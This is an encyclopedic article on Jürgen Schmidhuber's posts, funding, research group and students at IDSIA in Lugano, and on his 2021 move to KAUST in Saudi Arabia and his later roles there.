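# Jürgen Schmidhuber at IDSIA and KAUST

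## The institute he joined in 1995 and the posts he held there

Jürgen Schmidhuber (born 1963) is a German computer scientist who works on artificial neural networks, computer models that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. In 1997, he and Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory (LSTM), a network for sequences such as speech and text. Since 1995 he has been one of the heads of the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA, from its Italian name) in Lugano, in the Swiss canton of Ticino. Since October 2021 he has also worked at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia.

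IDSIA began as a private institute and now belongs jointly to two public universities, the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) in Lugano and the University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Southern Switzerland (SUPSI). SUPSI trains engineers and other professionals and does research with companies.

### Founding and near-closure

Angelo Dalle Molle (1908–2002) was a Venetian industrialist who made his fortune from Cynar, an artichoke aperitif. He gave millions of dollars to create the institute, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*, a 2018 profile of Schmidhuber. IDSIA was one of four Swiss research institutes he created through his foundation. Two others also worked on artificial intelligence and human-machine interaction, and the fourth worked on crops. The Dalle Molle Foundation's *Angello Dalle Molle* dates IDSIA to 1987,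 but SUPSI and USI both give 1988, the date the institute celebrates and the year of its first cantonal subsidy.

Carlo Lepori, a physicist who had worked with IDSIA from the start, spoke at its 35th anniversary in September 2023. He recalled that Dalle Molle wanted machines to understand people, rather than people having to address computers in binary code. USI (2023) published Lepori's recollections with those of several others who knew the institute in its early years.

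Dalle Molle also wanted research free of university bureaucracy, but his institute relied on public money almost from the start. The city of Lugano provided free rooms. The canton granted 300,000 francs a year in 1988 and doubled the sum in 1991, expecting a rise in the federal subsidy that never came. These figures are from *Sostegno del Cantone alla ricerca scientifica dell’Istituto Dalle Molle* (1998), a message from Canton Ticino's government to its parliament.

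By 1993 the canton was considering closing IDSIA. Giuseppe Buffi, a member of the cantonal government, had put the official Mauro Martinoni in charge of the project for a university in Ticino and asked him to visit the institute. Martinoni recalled at the anniversary that IDSIA had a good reputation in the rest of Switzerland but a poor one in Ticino. On his visit he met Lepori and Luca Maria Gambardella, a researcher in optimisation and robotics, and left with some hope for the institute.

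This is one official's recollection at a celebration thirty years later, and he did not say how far the plan had got. It does fit the budget history, since the canton kept the institute but cut its grant back to 300,000 francs from 1995, citing the missing federal money and its own finances.

### The 1995 arrival and the title of director

Schmidhuber joined IDSIA in 1995, the year of that cut. He had earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) in 1991, spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher in Colorado, and completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at TUM in 1993. TUM's notice of his 2004 appointment to a post in Munich described him as co-director of IDSIA since 1995.

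Who hired him remains unclear. Bloomberg Businessweek calls him "an early hire" without saying who hired him, though he joined seven years after the institute was founded. IDSIA still belonged to the foundation in 1995, so the foundation presumably made any formal appointment. Lepori and Gambardella were already there and may well have chosen him. At the anniversary, Gambardella said IDSIA had always looked for people smarter than those it already had, but USI's report of the speech does not connect the remark with Schmidhuber.

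In 1995 five professors from Brussels, Lausanne, Zurich, Geneva and Milan formed a scientific committee to follow IDSIA's work. On 18 December the Swiss government, the Federal Council, renewed the institute's federal recognition for 1996 to 1999 after a review by the Swiss Science Council. The renewal brought 300,000 francs a year, on condition that the canton paid a similar amount. In 1997 the American magazine *Business Week* ranked IDSIA fifth among institutes for artificial intelligence and robotics, and it was the only European institute on the list. By 1998 the institute was working on neural networks, Schmidhuber's field, and on optimisation and collective robotics, which were closer to Gambardella's.

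Schmidhuber's title varies with the source, even within a single year. *Schmidhuber Jürgen*, a profile for the 2016/17 teaching year from the USI institute ALaRI, lists him as "Director" since 1995. USI's *Jürgen Schmidhuber appointed Full Member of SATW* (April 2017) called him "Co-Director", and the consultancy BCG introduced him that year as "scientific director". The biography in KAUST's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* says he was the institute's director before he came to KAUST, while the list of memberships below it calls him scientific director, with the date 1995.

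"Co-director" fits the other directors' dates best, at least for the early years. Gambardella directed the institute from 1995 to 2020, according to USI's *Luca Maria Gambardella*, so he and Schmidhuber began in the same year. Lepori's dates are less clear. Dalle Molle Foundation's *The Foundation* lists him as a former director, and an undated biography, Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Carlo Lepori*, calls him co-director while he was a professor at SUPSI, which did not yet exist in 1995. IDSIA therefore seems to have had three directors at once for some years.

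How they divided the work can only be inferred. In 1998 the foundation had handed all current business to a committee of three, made up of its secretary Jean-Pierre Rausis and two people chosen by the canton, so the directors of the 1990s did not run the administration alone. In later years it was Gambardella who acted for the institute as a whole. When he gave up its management in March 2020, USI and SUPSI chose a SUPSI professor as acting director, although Schmidhuber was still in Lugano. This suggests that Schmidhuber did not have an equal share in the management, since an equal co-director would have been the obvious person to take over, though he may have been asked and refused.

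Most likely, Gambardella ran the institute alongside his own research, while Schmidhuber led a line of research under a similar-sounding title. "Scientific director" describes Schmidhuber's job better than "director" does. BCG was already using the phrase in 2017, so it predates the 2020 reorganisation.

### How a private institute came to have two public parents

By 1998 the foundation had put several million into starting its institutes and had decided to hand them over to local communities. The university in Geneva absorbed one, and the town of Martigny and the canton of Valais created a new foundation for another. Ticino had less freedom, because the federal government had recognised USI on condition that existing research institutes gradually join the new university structures.

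The cantonal government ruled out a private foundation and weighed SUPSI against USI. The councils of both schools wanted to work with IDSIA but held that it should legally belong to only one of them. The government proposed SUPSI because of how the institute was organised, the research and skills it had built up, and the wish to let it keep its name and autonomy. The government set the end of 1999 as the deadline for the transfer.

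That deadline probably explains why sources disagree on the year of affiliation. Gambardella gave 1999 in an interview with Switzerland Global Enterprise, the Swiss export promotion agency, but SUPSI gives 2000, as does Gambardella (2019) in *Innovation through Artificial Intelligence*, his slides for a talk in Zurich canton. Under the 1998 plan, SUPSI would hold the institute and USI would be its partner, so the two parent institutions did not start as equals.

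Each parent supplied something different:

- **Staff and salaries.** People at IDSIA come from both schools, chiefly from USI's Faculty of Informatics and SUPSI's Department of Innovative Technologies, and each school has its own administration there. The institute no longer draws on the foundation. In 2021 its director said that the canton supported it through the two schools, and that it competed for project grants on top, as USI (2021) reported.
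- **Degrees.** SUPSI lists bachelor's and master's programmes under its own department and the PhD programmes under USI.
- **Applied projects.** These belong more naturally to SUPSI, though both schools share in them. Gambardella told Switzerland Global Enterprise that the Swiss National Science Foundation supported the academic projects and that the federal Commission for Technology and Innovation backed the applied ones. His 2019 slides set 2.0 million (he gave no currency) beside 100 papers a year and another 2.0 million beside 15 to 20 running projects. The partners he listed ranged from Novartis and UBS to a local newspaper, *Corriere del Ticino*.

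Mauro Dell'Ambrogio, who had been secretary general of USI and director general of SUPSI, called this double affiliation unique in Switzerland.

### Professorships up to 2021

Schmidhuber became a professor at one of IDSIA's two parent schools, then at his old university in Munich, and then at the other parent school. IDSIA's own posts did not carry that rank.

| Period | Post | What came with it |
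|---|---|---|
| From 1995 | Co-director, later scientific director, IDSIA | Leadership of research in Lugano |
| From 2003 | Professor, SUPSI | A chair in the school that was to hold IDSIA; no doctoral programme of its own |
| 30 September 2004 to April 2009 | Associate professor of cognitive robotics, TUM | Courses in Munich, a robotics laboratory, a university that awards doctorates |
| 2009 to 2021 | Full professor of artificial intelligence, USI | A chair in Lugano at a university with PhD programmes; one course a year as of 2018 |

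The right to award doctorates explains much of this. A computer science research group depends on doctoral students, who need a university to examine them. The Munich post met that need, which a SUPSI professorship could not, and it also gave him access to expensive robots.

IDSIA and Schmidhuber's Munich group shared people. His page for the group, *TU Munich Cogbotlab*, lists IDSIA as a partner and names Alex Graves, Marcus Hutter, Shane Legg and Daan Wierstra among the members. USI also counts Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, as an IDSIA graduate. The Munich page lists courses for the summer of 2008 and the following winter, so Schmidhuber was still teaching there shortly before he left.

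Schmidhuber became a full professor at USI in 2009 and gave up his Munich professorship the same year. The USI chair gave him both professorial rank and access to doctoral programmes in the city where he already worked. It also tied him to IDSIA's second parent institution while he helped to lead IDSIA, which the canton had planned to place legally inside SUPSI.

It is uncertain which of these posts paid him, and when. Before 2000 his salary presumably came from the institute's mixture of foundation money and subsidies. SUPSI is the most plausible employer for the next few years. USI probably took over paying him in 2009, since a full professorship normally carries a salary. But the profiles list titles and years, not how much of his working time each post took up, and TUM may have paid him for part of the period from 2004. It is also uncertain when the SUPSI professorship ended, because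 ALaRI still listed it for 2016/17, eight years after he had moved to the USI chair.

### One director and three scientific directors

On 31 March 2020, USI (2020) announced that the two schools had renewed their agreement on IDSIA and that Gambardella was stepping down as director. He wanted to concentrate on research and teaching and to help build a new business in Ticino, which he could no longer combine with the directorship. He kept his full professorship at USI. The schools planned to hold an open competition for his successor and to draw up a four-year development plan.

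Andrea Emilio Rizzoli, a researcher at IDSIA since 1996 and a SUPSI professor since 2005, became acting director on 1 April 2020. SUPSI's management made him permanent director that December, according to USI's *Prof. Andrea Emilio Rizzoli has been appointed as Director of IDSIA* (2020). Under the new agreement, the director must also be an adjunct professor in USI's Faculty of Informatics. The institute moved that year to the new East Campus in Lugano, which also houses USI's informatics faculty and SUPSI's Department of Innovative Technologies.

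Schmidhuber is one of three scientific directors who support Rizzoli, the institute's director. Cesare Alippi, a professor at USI and at the Politecnico di Milano, joined Schmidhuber and Marco Zaffalon in that role in May 2023, according to USI's *Cesare Alippi appointed scientific director of IDSIA* (2023). SUPSI still lists all four in these posts.

In December 2019 Gambardella said the institute had about 80 people, including 8 professors, 36 postdoctoral researchers and software engineers, 19 doctoral students and 10 master's students. In September 2023 USI said the institute had 130 staff. Some of the growth may come from a wider definition of who belongs to IDSIA. The 2020 agreement brought staff of both schools under one name, and USI now lists six of its full professors as members of the institute.

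## How his research group was funded, staffed and equipped

Schmidhuber's group in Lugano ran mainly on grants that each lasted a few years. He used each grant to hire doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who published papers and entered competitions. Most then left, and he cited their results when he applied for the next grant or advertised the next job.

### How the cycle worked

The Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of basic research, supported a series of the group's projects on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The projects started in 2007, 2009, 2012 and 2015. Tom Schaul was a beneficiary of one of the first two, according to USI's *Theory and Practice of Reinforcement Learning*. He took his doctorate in the group and helped to write PyBrain, a public software library for machine learning.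 In 2011 he moved to New York University as a postdoc with Yann LeCun, another leading neural network researcher, and in 2013 he joined DeepMind in London.

The application for the 2015 grant drew on the work of Schaul and his colleagues. Its summary, in USI's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning*, credits the earlier projects with 60 publications since 2009, including four award winners. The count is the group's own, and the text was meant to persuade a funder. The new grant ran for only a year, from February 2015 to January 2016.

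Job notices were often for a single project. In July 2008, *Jobs at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA* (Schmidhuber, 2008) advertised positions for a postdoc at about 72,000 francs a year and a developer at about 62,000, to work on handwriting recognition with the Swiss company Lifeware. In November 2013, IDSIA (2013) advertised a postdoctoral fellowship on ProtoTouch, a project on touch displays that had started that year. The notice opened with the team's competition wins and offered "a highly competitive Swiss salary".

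Stays in the group were short. Neurotree, an online family tree of academics, lists one postdoc with Schmidhuber in 1998–1999, another in 2009–2011, and a doctoral student from 2010 to 2014. The student's four years match the terms of a doctoral post that IDSIA advertised for April 2003 in *One PhD Student Position Available*. The first contract was for two years, normally with an extension, and the student was to finish the thesis within three to four years.

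### Where the money came from

USI's *Juergen Schmidhuber* lists 39 completed projects under his name. Seventeen started between 1995 and 2007, another 17 between 2009 and 2013, and five after that. Seven started in 2009, the year he took up his chair at USI, more than in any other year. The list gives no grant amounts, so the later decline in the number of projects may only mean that the grants were larger.

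In March 2015 Schmidhuber answered questions from the public on the website Reddit. He said that the Swiss National Science Foundation, the German Research Foundation and EU projects had mostly funded his laboratories in Switzerland and Munich. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* reproduces many of his replies. The German money presumably went to the Munich group. In Lugano there were three kinds of project:

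- **Swiss basic research.** One of these grants supported work on LSTM from October 1997 to September 2000. Another, RNNAIssance, ran from November 2016 to February 2020.
- **European consortia.** The group was one partner among several in projects on robots, artificial hands and touch. In one of them, apparently NeuralDynamics (2011), the university in Bochum led the work and received €1.35 million, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. A consortium's budget therefore says little about what reached Lugano.
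- **Work for companies.** The list includes automatic surface inspection (2010) and text recognition for "a major automotive supplier" (2013). A project on reading filled-in forms (2009) was joint with Gambardella.

The most popular question put to Schmidhuber on Reddit was why his group did not publish the code behind its competition wins. He pointed to PyBrain and other public code, but said industrial projects made some of the rest hard to release. He also conceded that the group had published less than it could have.

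### The ERC grant AlgoRNN

The largest grant with a known amount is AlgoRNN, a European Research Council (ERC) Advanced Grant. These grants fund one multi-year project by an established researcher, so the money is not split among a consortium. AlgoRNN aimed to build recurrent neural networks that could learn kinds of algorithm that existing ones could not. Recurrent networks, which include LSTM, have feedback connections that let them keep information from earlier in a sequence.

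Schmidhuber won the ERC grant in June 2017, according to USI's *A new ERC Grant for research in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). On 18 July, he announced in *ERC Grant* (Schmidhuber, 2017) that he intended to hire "numerous PhD students and postdocs" on this and other grants over two years. Work started on 1 October. He was still looking for more people in July 2019, and that December the group planned to interview candidates at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, in Vancouver.

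Opendata, web and dolomites' *Recurrent Neural Networks and Related Machines That Learn Algorithms*, which copies CORDIS data, lists an EU contribution of €2,500,000, all of it to USI, and a planned end in September 2022. USI's *AlgoRNN* and CORDIS's *Recurrent Neural Networks and Related Machines That Learn Algorithms* show that the project ran 18 months longer, until 31 March 2024. The reason for the extension is not clear, though it covers the period after Schmidhuber joined KAUST.

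The table estimates how many people the €2.5 million grant could pay for, based on advertised Swiss salaries. For doctoral students, it uses the midpoint of the 47,000 to 50,000 francs that Idiap, the Dalle Molle institute in Martigny, offered for a 2018 start. For postdocs, it uses the starting salary of 80,000 francs in SUPSI's *Postdoc in deep and reinforcement learning at IDSIA Lugano Switzerland*. At an assumed rate of 1.10 francs to the euro, the grant is worth 2.75 million francs.

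| Estimate | Doctoral students | Postdocs |
|---|---|---|
| Gross salary a year | 48,500 francs | 80,000 francs |
| Years of work if the whole grant went on gross salaries | 57 | 34 |
| Years of work after overheads and employer's contributions | 39 | 24 |

The last row is more realistic because it deducts a fifth of the grant for the university's overheads, the ERC's standard rate at the time, and adds 15% to each salary for social insurance and pensions. The remaining money, split evenly between doctoral and postdoctoral posts, would have paid for about three doctoral students and two postdocs for the full six and a half years. Spending on computers, travel or any part of Schmidhuber's own salary would have reduced those numbers.

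More people than this worked on AlgoRNN's subject. About a dozen of Schmidhuber's co-authors recur in the project's list of publications on CORDIS, including Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie, Imanol Schlag, Louis Kirsch and Francesco Faccio. Some must have drawn pay from elsewhere for at least part of the time. Schlag, for instance, also appears as a collaborator on RNNAIssance. The project met its goals, according to the group's own assessment in its final report to the EU.

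### How large the group was

There is no reliable series of head counts for Schmidhuber's own group. The institute's totals include the groups of the other professors, and the 25 employees that NNAISENSE had in 2018 worked for a private company. What remains is a few lists of people on single projects:

- Six IDSIA members worked on MindRACES, a European project that began in 2005, according to MindRACES's *IDSIA*. They included Schmidhuber, his fellow director Lepori, Marcus Hutter and Daan Wierstra.
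- Four collaborators worked under Schmidhuber on RNNAIssance between 2016 and 2020, according to USI's *RNNAIssance*.

Both are minimum figures, because several projects ran at once. His group had at most 19 doctoral students in December 2019, since that was the total for the whole institute. A group of 10 to 15 people in the late 2010s would fit these figures, but that is a guess.

Pay at IDSIA rose over the years. The doctoral post of 2003 paid about 35,000 francs a year. In 2012 another IDSIA group, working on scheduling theory, advertised about 45,000 for a doctoral student and 75,000 for a postdoc (IDSIA, 2012).

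### The building, the robots and the computers

The group worked in a former schoolhouse in Manno, outside Lugano, until it moved to the East Campus in 2020. The building stood between a petrol station, a motorway and some farms. When Bloomberg Businessweek visited in February 2018, it looked dull from outside but was full of experimental drones and humanoid robots.

European projects probably paid for much of the robot work. Three that started in 2009 were about robots or the control of their bodies. One of them, IM-CLeVeR (Intrinsically Motivated Cumulative Learning Versatile Robots), ran until May 2013 and aimed to develop robots that build up skills through something like curiosity.

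For large computations the group could use Piz Daint, the Swiss national supercomputer in Lugano. In 2017 it was the third fastest in the world and had more than 5,000 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out the many parallel calculations neural networks need. Both USI and Schmidhuber advertised "direct access" to it. This was an attraction for recruits, but researchers from all over Switzerland shared the machine, and neither announcement gave the group's share of its time. The AlgoRNN plan also included the group's own machine, which CORDIS describes as "a rather cheap, GPU-based mini-brain".

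### The competition wins of 2009 to 2012

Competitions let a small group prove itself against larger ones. The organisers set a task, kept the test data secret and scored every entry the same way. Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) lists eight wins by 2012. His March 2012 announcement, *Fast Deep Neural Nets Excel in Visual Pattern Recognition Competitions*, includes seven of them, and the eighth came later that year.

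| Date | Competition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | French handwriting, ICDAR conference | First, with LSTM |
| 2009 | Farsi and Arabic characters, ICDAR | First, with LSTM |
| 2009 | Arabic handwriting, ICDAR | First, with LSTM |
| January 2011 | German traffic signs, online | First and second |
| June 2011 | Chinese handwriting, ICDAR | First |
| August 2011 | Traffic signs, on site at the IJCNN conference | First, with 0.56% errors; the only method to beat humans |
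| March 2012 | Outlining structures in microscope images, ISBI conference | First on all three measures |
| 2012 | Finding dividing cells in breast cancer images, ICPR conference | First of 14 entries |

Different people won the earlier and later contests. Alex Graves, a doctoral student and then a postdoc with Schmidhuber, wrote the software that won the 2009 contests. Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Jonathan Masci and Alessandro Giusti were among those who worked on the image-recognition systems that won in 2011 and 2012. The group kept winning after its first successful team had begun to break up, which suggests that its hiring could replace people who left.

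The count of eight wins needs some care, since three came from one conference in 2009 and two were on traffic signs. By late 2013 the group was counting nine. The size of the field is known only for the cancer contest, where 129 companies, universities and institutes registered but just 14 sent in results, according to Schmidhuber in Kurzweil Library's November 2012 interview, *How bio-inspired deep learning keeps winning competitions*. "Better than humans" applied only to the particular test. Even so, wins on secret data across such different tasks are much better evidence of the group's quality than its descriptions of itself.

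### Was IDSIA a top-ten AI laboratory?

According to his biography on VideoLectures, a site for recorded lectures, Schmidhuber helped turn IDSIA into "one of the world's top ten AI labs (the smallest!)". The biography cites *Business Week* and dates from 2009 or later, but the ranking behind the claim is from 1997.

The claim is accurate for that year. According to IDSIA, the magazine's "X-Lab Survey" ranked the institute fourth in biologically inspired computer science and in the top ten for artificial intelligence. The cantonal government reports fifth place for AI and robotics, which is consistent with IDSIA's account if it refers to the broader category.

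The ranking is weak evidence about Schmidhuber's group, though. He had been in Lugano for only two years, and LSTM appeared in the same year as the ranking, so LSTM's later success cannot have influenced the result. "Biologically inspired" describes Gambardella's work at least as well as Schmidhuber's. Gambardella and Marco Dorigo developed ant colony optimisation, a method that finds short routes by imitating the trails ants leave, and their best-known paper on it also came out in 1997. The ranking shows that IDSIA as a whole had a good international reputation early on, but the competition results are a better guide to the 2010s.

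### Hutter, Legg and the move to DeepMind

Marcus Hutter joined Schmidhuber's group in 2000. He had a doctorate in particle physics and wanted a mathematical theory of general intelligence. At IDSIA he developed AIXI, a description of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run AIXI in full. Schmidhuber told his Reddit audience that AIXI had given the field theoretical credibility for the first time.

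A 2001 project on universal inductive inference and sequential decision theory probably paid for some of Hutter's work, since it closely matches his subject. Hutter later became a professor at the Australian National University and then a senior researcher at DeepMind.

Shane Legg came to IDSIA as a doctoral student supervised by Hutter, and in 2005 the two published an intelligence test for machines. Google bought DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, in January 2014 for about $500 million. Accounts of Legg's time in Lugano tend to credit Schmidhuber. IDSIA describes Legg as a doctoral student "in Prof. Schmidhuber's group", and Bloomberg Businessweek calls him a "former Schmidhuber protégé". Both descriptions can be true, because Hutter worked in the group that Schmidhuber led, but Legg's close scientific guidance came from Hutter. Schmidhuber contributed by bringing Hutter to Lugano and supporting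 a line of theory that few other institutions supported.

Wierstra, who had been supported by a 2006 grant for recurrent networks, also joined DeepMind, as its fourth member. Graves went first to the Toronto laboratory of Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, and then to DeepMind. By 2015 Schmidhuber was joking that the company had become "some sort of retirement home for my former students".

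### NNAISENSE and the competition for staff

A public institute could not match what large technology companies paid. In 2014 Schmidhuber and four former students founded NNAISENSE, a few blocks from the university. The company took on projects in manufacturing, health and finance, and one of its first was self-parking software for the carmaker Audi. A Spanish investor, Alma Mundi Ventures, invested a few million dollars. In 2018 the company had 25 employees, many of them Schmidhuber's former students. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that paying them private-sector rates for ambitious work was a way to keep them in Lugano when firms such as DeepMind could offer more.

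NNAISENSE held a capable team together for a time. In 2017 it beat 441 other contestants in Learning to Run, a contest to make a simulated human body run as fast as possible. But the company came too late to keep Legg, Wierstra and Schaul, who had all gone to DeepMind before 2014. Nobody has published figures on how many people stayed in Lugano because of it. It also recruited from the same pool as the university group, and the December 2019 notice for AlgoRNN linked to NNAISENSE's own vacancies. Schmidhuber was the company's chief scientist in 2017 and is now a "former president" of it, according to the European Commission's profile of him.

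### His reputation among other researchers

Schmidhuber's disputes over scientific credit may also have affected recruitment. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that other leading AI researchers, whom it did not name, privately called him egomaniacal and deceptive. They objected to him interrupting talks and demanding that speakers acknowledge earlier work, often his own. He replied that he corrected the record for other people too, and that dated publications prove who was first. He also asked the magazine to leave out his rivalries, saying he was content that "everybody is using LSTM".

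The quarrels do not seem to have harmed his students' careers much. Hinton and LeCun, two of the researchers he argued with most publicly about credit, both took on people from his group, and LeCun sat on Masci's doctoral committee. It is harder to know whether the quarrels deterred good applicants. On Reddit, Schmidhuber attributed his limited contact with the North American laboratories mainly to distance. He had also largely stopped going to NeurIPS in the years when it favoured other methods, which will have made the group less visible to the students it needed to hire.

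## The move to KAUST in 2021 and the posts he kept in Lugano

On 1 October 2021 Schmidhuber became director of the KAUST AI Initiative, the university's programme for artificial intelligence across all its departments. KAUST, on the Red Sea coast north of Jeddah, opened in 2009 with an endowment of $10 billion, which allowed it to plan on a larger scale than a group in Lugano that depended on successive grants. Schmidhuber gave up his full professorship at USI in Lugano but kept a smaller post there and his title at IDSIA.

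### What KAUST hired him to do

The division that employs KAUST's computer scientists announced the appointment in early September 2021. KAUST wanted him to plan the initiative's research, recruit professors, develop teaching and start-up programmes, and work with public bodies and companies in Saudi Arabia and abroad. Later that month KAUST put recruitment first and added "top student prospects" to the people he was to recruit. Unlike his role at IDSIA, the job was mainly to build an organisation.

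The initiative already had leaders. Wolfgang Heidrich was its founding interim director, and Bernard Ghanem stayed on and became Schmidhuber's deputy. KAUST had also hired Lawrence Carin, until then vice president for research at Duke University, as provost in January 2021. In July of that year, Saudi Arabia ranked among the top 20 countries by number of papers at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. All the Saudi papers came from KAUST, according to *Leading the Future of AI Research*, an article the university published that autumn. The article presented Schmidhuber's international reputation as a way to give the effort more weight and speed it up.

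KAUST expected AI to help analyse data from Saudi Arabia's "gigaprojects", the government's very large development schemes, and to play a big part in hydrogen, carbon capture, solar and wind power. These aims are part of Vision 2030, the government's plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. One of the plan's targets was to cut time spent at ports by 54%. The initiative's government partner was to be the National Center for AI, part of the state's data and AI authority. They were to work together on academic programmes, support for start-ups, and data and infrastructure for research.

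### What he could offer recruits, and why he went

Less than eight weeks after he started, Schmidhuber advertised jobs on a machine learning mailing list. In *Hiring Faculty, PostDocs, and PhD Students in AI at KAUST* (Schmidhuber, 2021), he promised "enormous resources" for basic and applied research, competitive salaries, free housing and no taxes. He gave no salary figures, so the pay cannot be compared directly with that of the Lugano posts, but a postdoc who paid neither rent nor income tax could save far more of a given salary than one in Switzerland.

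The notice was also much broader than his Swiss ones. He was looking for professors in fundamental AI, and for scientists in other fields with experience collecting data for machine learning. These scientists could work in any of 12 existing KAUST centres, on subjects from solar cells and catalysis to desert agriculture and the Red Sea. He also wanted people to build soft robots that would learn like babies, through their own experiments and without damaging themselves. For his own group, which would continue with LSTM and related networks, he was hiring postdocs and doctoral students.

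He has mostly cited research conditions as his reason for going. "KAUST offered excellent conditions and made it easy to switch," he told the Middle East news site Al-Monitor in May 2024 (*AI pioneer Schmidhuber bets on Saudi Arabia for trillion-dollar breakthrough*). In 2023 he said that KAUST's leaders knew AI would change everything and had "convinced me to come here" (Arab News, *AI will contribute to ‘new Golden Age for science’ says top KAUST academic*).

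He has also often praised KAUST for having the highest "impact per faculty" of any university. He told Al-Monitor that it held this distinction in 2016, five years before he arrived, and named no other year. This ratio favours small, research-focused universities and shows little about AI in particular.

Money probably mattered too, though he has not said so. When he moved, his ERC grant was due to end within a year. KAUST could fund a group without a new grant application every few years.

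### Objections to the move

Direct criticism of Schmidhuber for taking a Saudi post is hard to find. The closest thing to it is concern about KAUST's links with China. In 2023, 34% of the university's postdoctoral researchers were Chinese, and that October the Financial Times reported fears inside KAUST that collaboration with China could cut off its access to American-made chips. When Al-Monitor asked Schmidhuber whether the rivalry between the US and China might affect his work, he said he could not predict what superpowers would do, and added that "we are all hoping" there would be no shortage of AI chips.

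That answer does not address whether KAUST should limit its Chinese collaborations to protect its chip supply. Large neural networks need many of these chips, and in July 2024 Ghanem told Arab News that progress in Saudi Arabia would slow without enough of them.

A more obvious objection to working in Saudi Arabia is the government's human rights record. Neither Al-Monitor nor Arab News reported any answer from him to it. *AI, Oil, and Power*, a post on the blog The Digital Speaker, asked whether his move was about innovation or was "just another geopolitical chess move", but that question is more about Saudi policy than about him.

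### What changed at KAUST after he arrived

KAUST had 17 papers at NeurIPS in 2021, according to Schmidhuber's job notice, and 24 in 2022, according to his home page. His appointment cannot explain the 2021 figure, because submissions were due in May 2021, months before he started.

His arrival might explain part of the increase of seven papers. But NeurIPS accepted about a seventh more papers in 2022, so KAUST would have gained about two just by keeping its share. New professors can't have contributed much, since the 2022 deadline fell only six months after he advertised for them. Any contribution from his arrival most likely came from his own group's papers. Some of that would only reflect his new affiliation, because a paper written mostly in Lugano could now count for KAUST.

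Nobody has published a breakdown of the 24 papers by research group. The computer science index dblp lists at least two ICML papers and two NeurIPS papers by Schmidhuber in 2024. If 2022 was similar, other people at KAUST wrote most of the 24. Schmidhuber acknowledged in the job notice that KAUST was already strong in computer vision, Ghanem's field.

There is better evidence for his effect on recruitment and teaching, though it is not conclusive:

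- **Young researchers.** In March 2022 KAUST held a "Rising Stars in AI" symposium, at which doctoral students, postdocs and new professors presented recent conference papers in person. It has become a regular event. KAUST chose 25 speakers from more than 430 applicants for the fifth one, in February 2026. A meeting like this lets a university look over possible recruits, but there is no published count of how many speakers KAUST later hired.
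- **Saudi students.** Schmidhuber spoke at the launch of KAUST's 2023 summer schools in AI, one for secondary school pupils and one for undergraduates. He said that people trained by the KAUST Academy had found jobs at the oil company Aramco and at the state AI authority. Sultan Albarakati led the programme, however, so its results are not mainly Schmidhuber's.
- **Research for industry.** His main example in 2024 was an "artificial chemist", a neural network that learns from past reactions to predict what a new one will produce. He hoped it would help find materials for capturing carbon from the air and membranes for desalinating seawater. At that stage these were possible uses, not products.

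Keeping people was difficult in Saudi Arabia too. Schmidhuber told Al-Monitor that foreign companies and laboratories were trying to poach KAUST's AI researchers and that its doctoral students normally received excellent offers from elsewhere, though he thought Gulf countries were getting better at hiring some of them back. DeepMind had similarly drawn people away from Lugano ten years before.

KAUST has not published how many professors it hired through the AI Initiative or how many of them stayed. These are the most important figures for judging Schmidhuber's first task.

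### From director of the AI Initiative to co-chair

Schmidhuber's title at KAUST changed in 2024. In May, Al-Monitor still described him as head of the AI Initiative. On 1 July, KAUST announced a Center of Excellence for Generative AI. Ghanem spoke for the center as its chair in Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s KAUST is pushing the envelope on Generative AI possibilities* (2024). In September, KAUST (2024) named Ghanem as chair and Schmidhuber as co-chair.

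ChatGPT had made generative AI a strategic concern for many governments after 2022, and KAUST justified the centre partly by citing a forecast that the sector would make up 3% of Saudi Arabia's economic output by 2030. Schmidhuber's new title came with a wider reorganisation around national priorities, in which KAUST also set up centres for health, renewable energy and food security.

The new centre seems to have replaced the AI Initiative, at least for Schmidhuber. An earlier KAUST profile quoted his hope that "the new AI initiative" would contribute to a golden age for science. The current profile has the same sentence but names the centre instead. KAUST still lists his directorship of the initiative among his memberships, dated 2021 with no end date, but the biography above that list mentions only the new post.

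The change reversed the order of the two men, since Ghanem had been Schmidhuber's deputy in 2021. KAUST has not said why it put Ghanem first, but the centre's work may partly explain it. KAUST's *Generative AI* describes a central "GenAI Factory" that develops general models and four other research areas that adapt them for health, sustainability, energy and the wider economy. The centre also has to find partners, train people outside the university and make its models usable by non-experts. This work needs a manager on site, and Schmidhuber also had commitments in Switzerland. He may also have preferred research to administration.

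His duties appear to have shrunk. In 2021 he was to plan the initiative's research and recruit its professors. KAUST now describes him as leading research projects, contributing to teaching programmes and dealing with outside organisations. He remains a professor of computer science with his own research group.

### What he kept in Lugano

Schmidhuber's professorship in Lugano had ended by the time of KAUST's 2021 notice, but he was still scientific director at IDSIA. The notice described him as "most recently" holding both jobs, which implied that both had ended. In its earlier profile of him, KAUST dated his IDSIA post from March 1995 to the present and listed him from 2021 as an adjunct professor at USI, which is an affiliation with the university rather than a regular chair.

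The Swiss listings match that account. SUPSI still listed him as one of IDSIA's three scientific directors in May 2026, and USI listed him as an adjunct professor in July. SUPSI and USI are IDSIA's parent schools, so they are more reliable sources on his Lugano posts than KAUST is.

| Organisation | Before October 2021 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| KAUST | No post | Professor; director of the AI Initiative, then co-chair of the generative AI centre from 2024 |
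| IDSIA | Scientific director | Scientific director |
| USI | Full professor | Adjunct professor |
| AIRI, a non-profit AI institute in Moscow | Adviser from 2021 (month unknown) | Chief scientific advisor, still on his KAUST profile |
| Sakana AI | No post | Chief Scientific Advisor from September 2026 |

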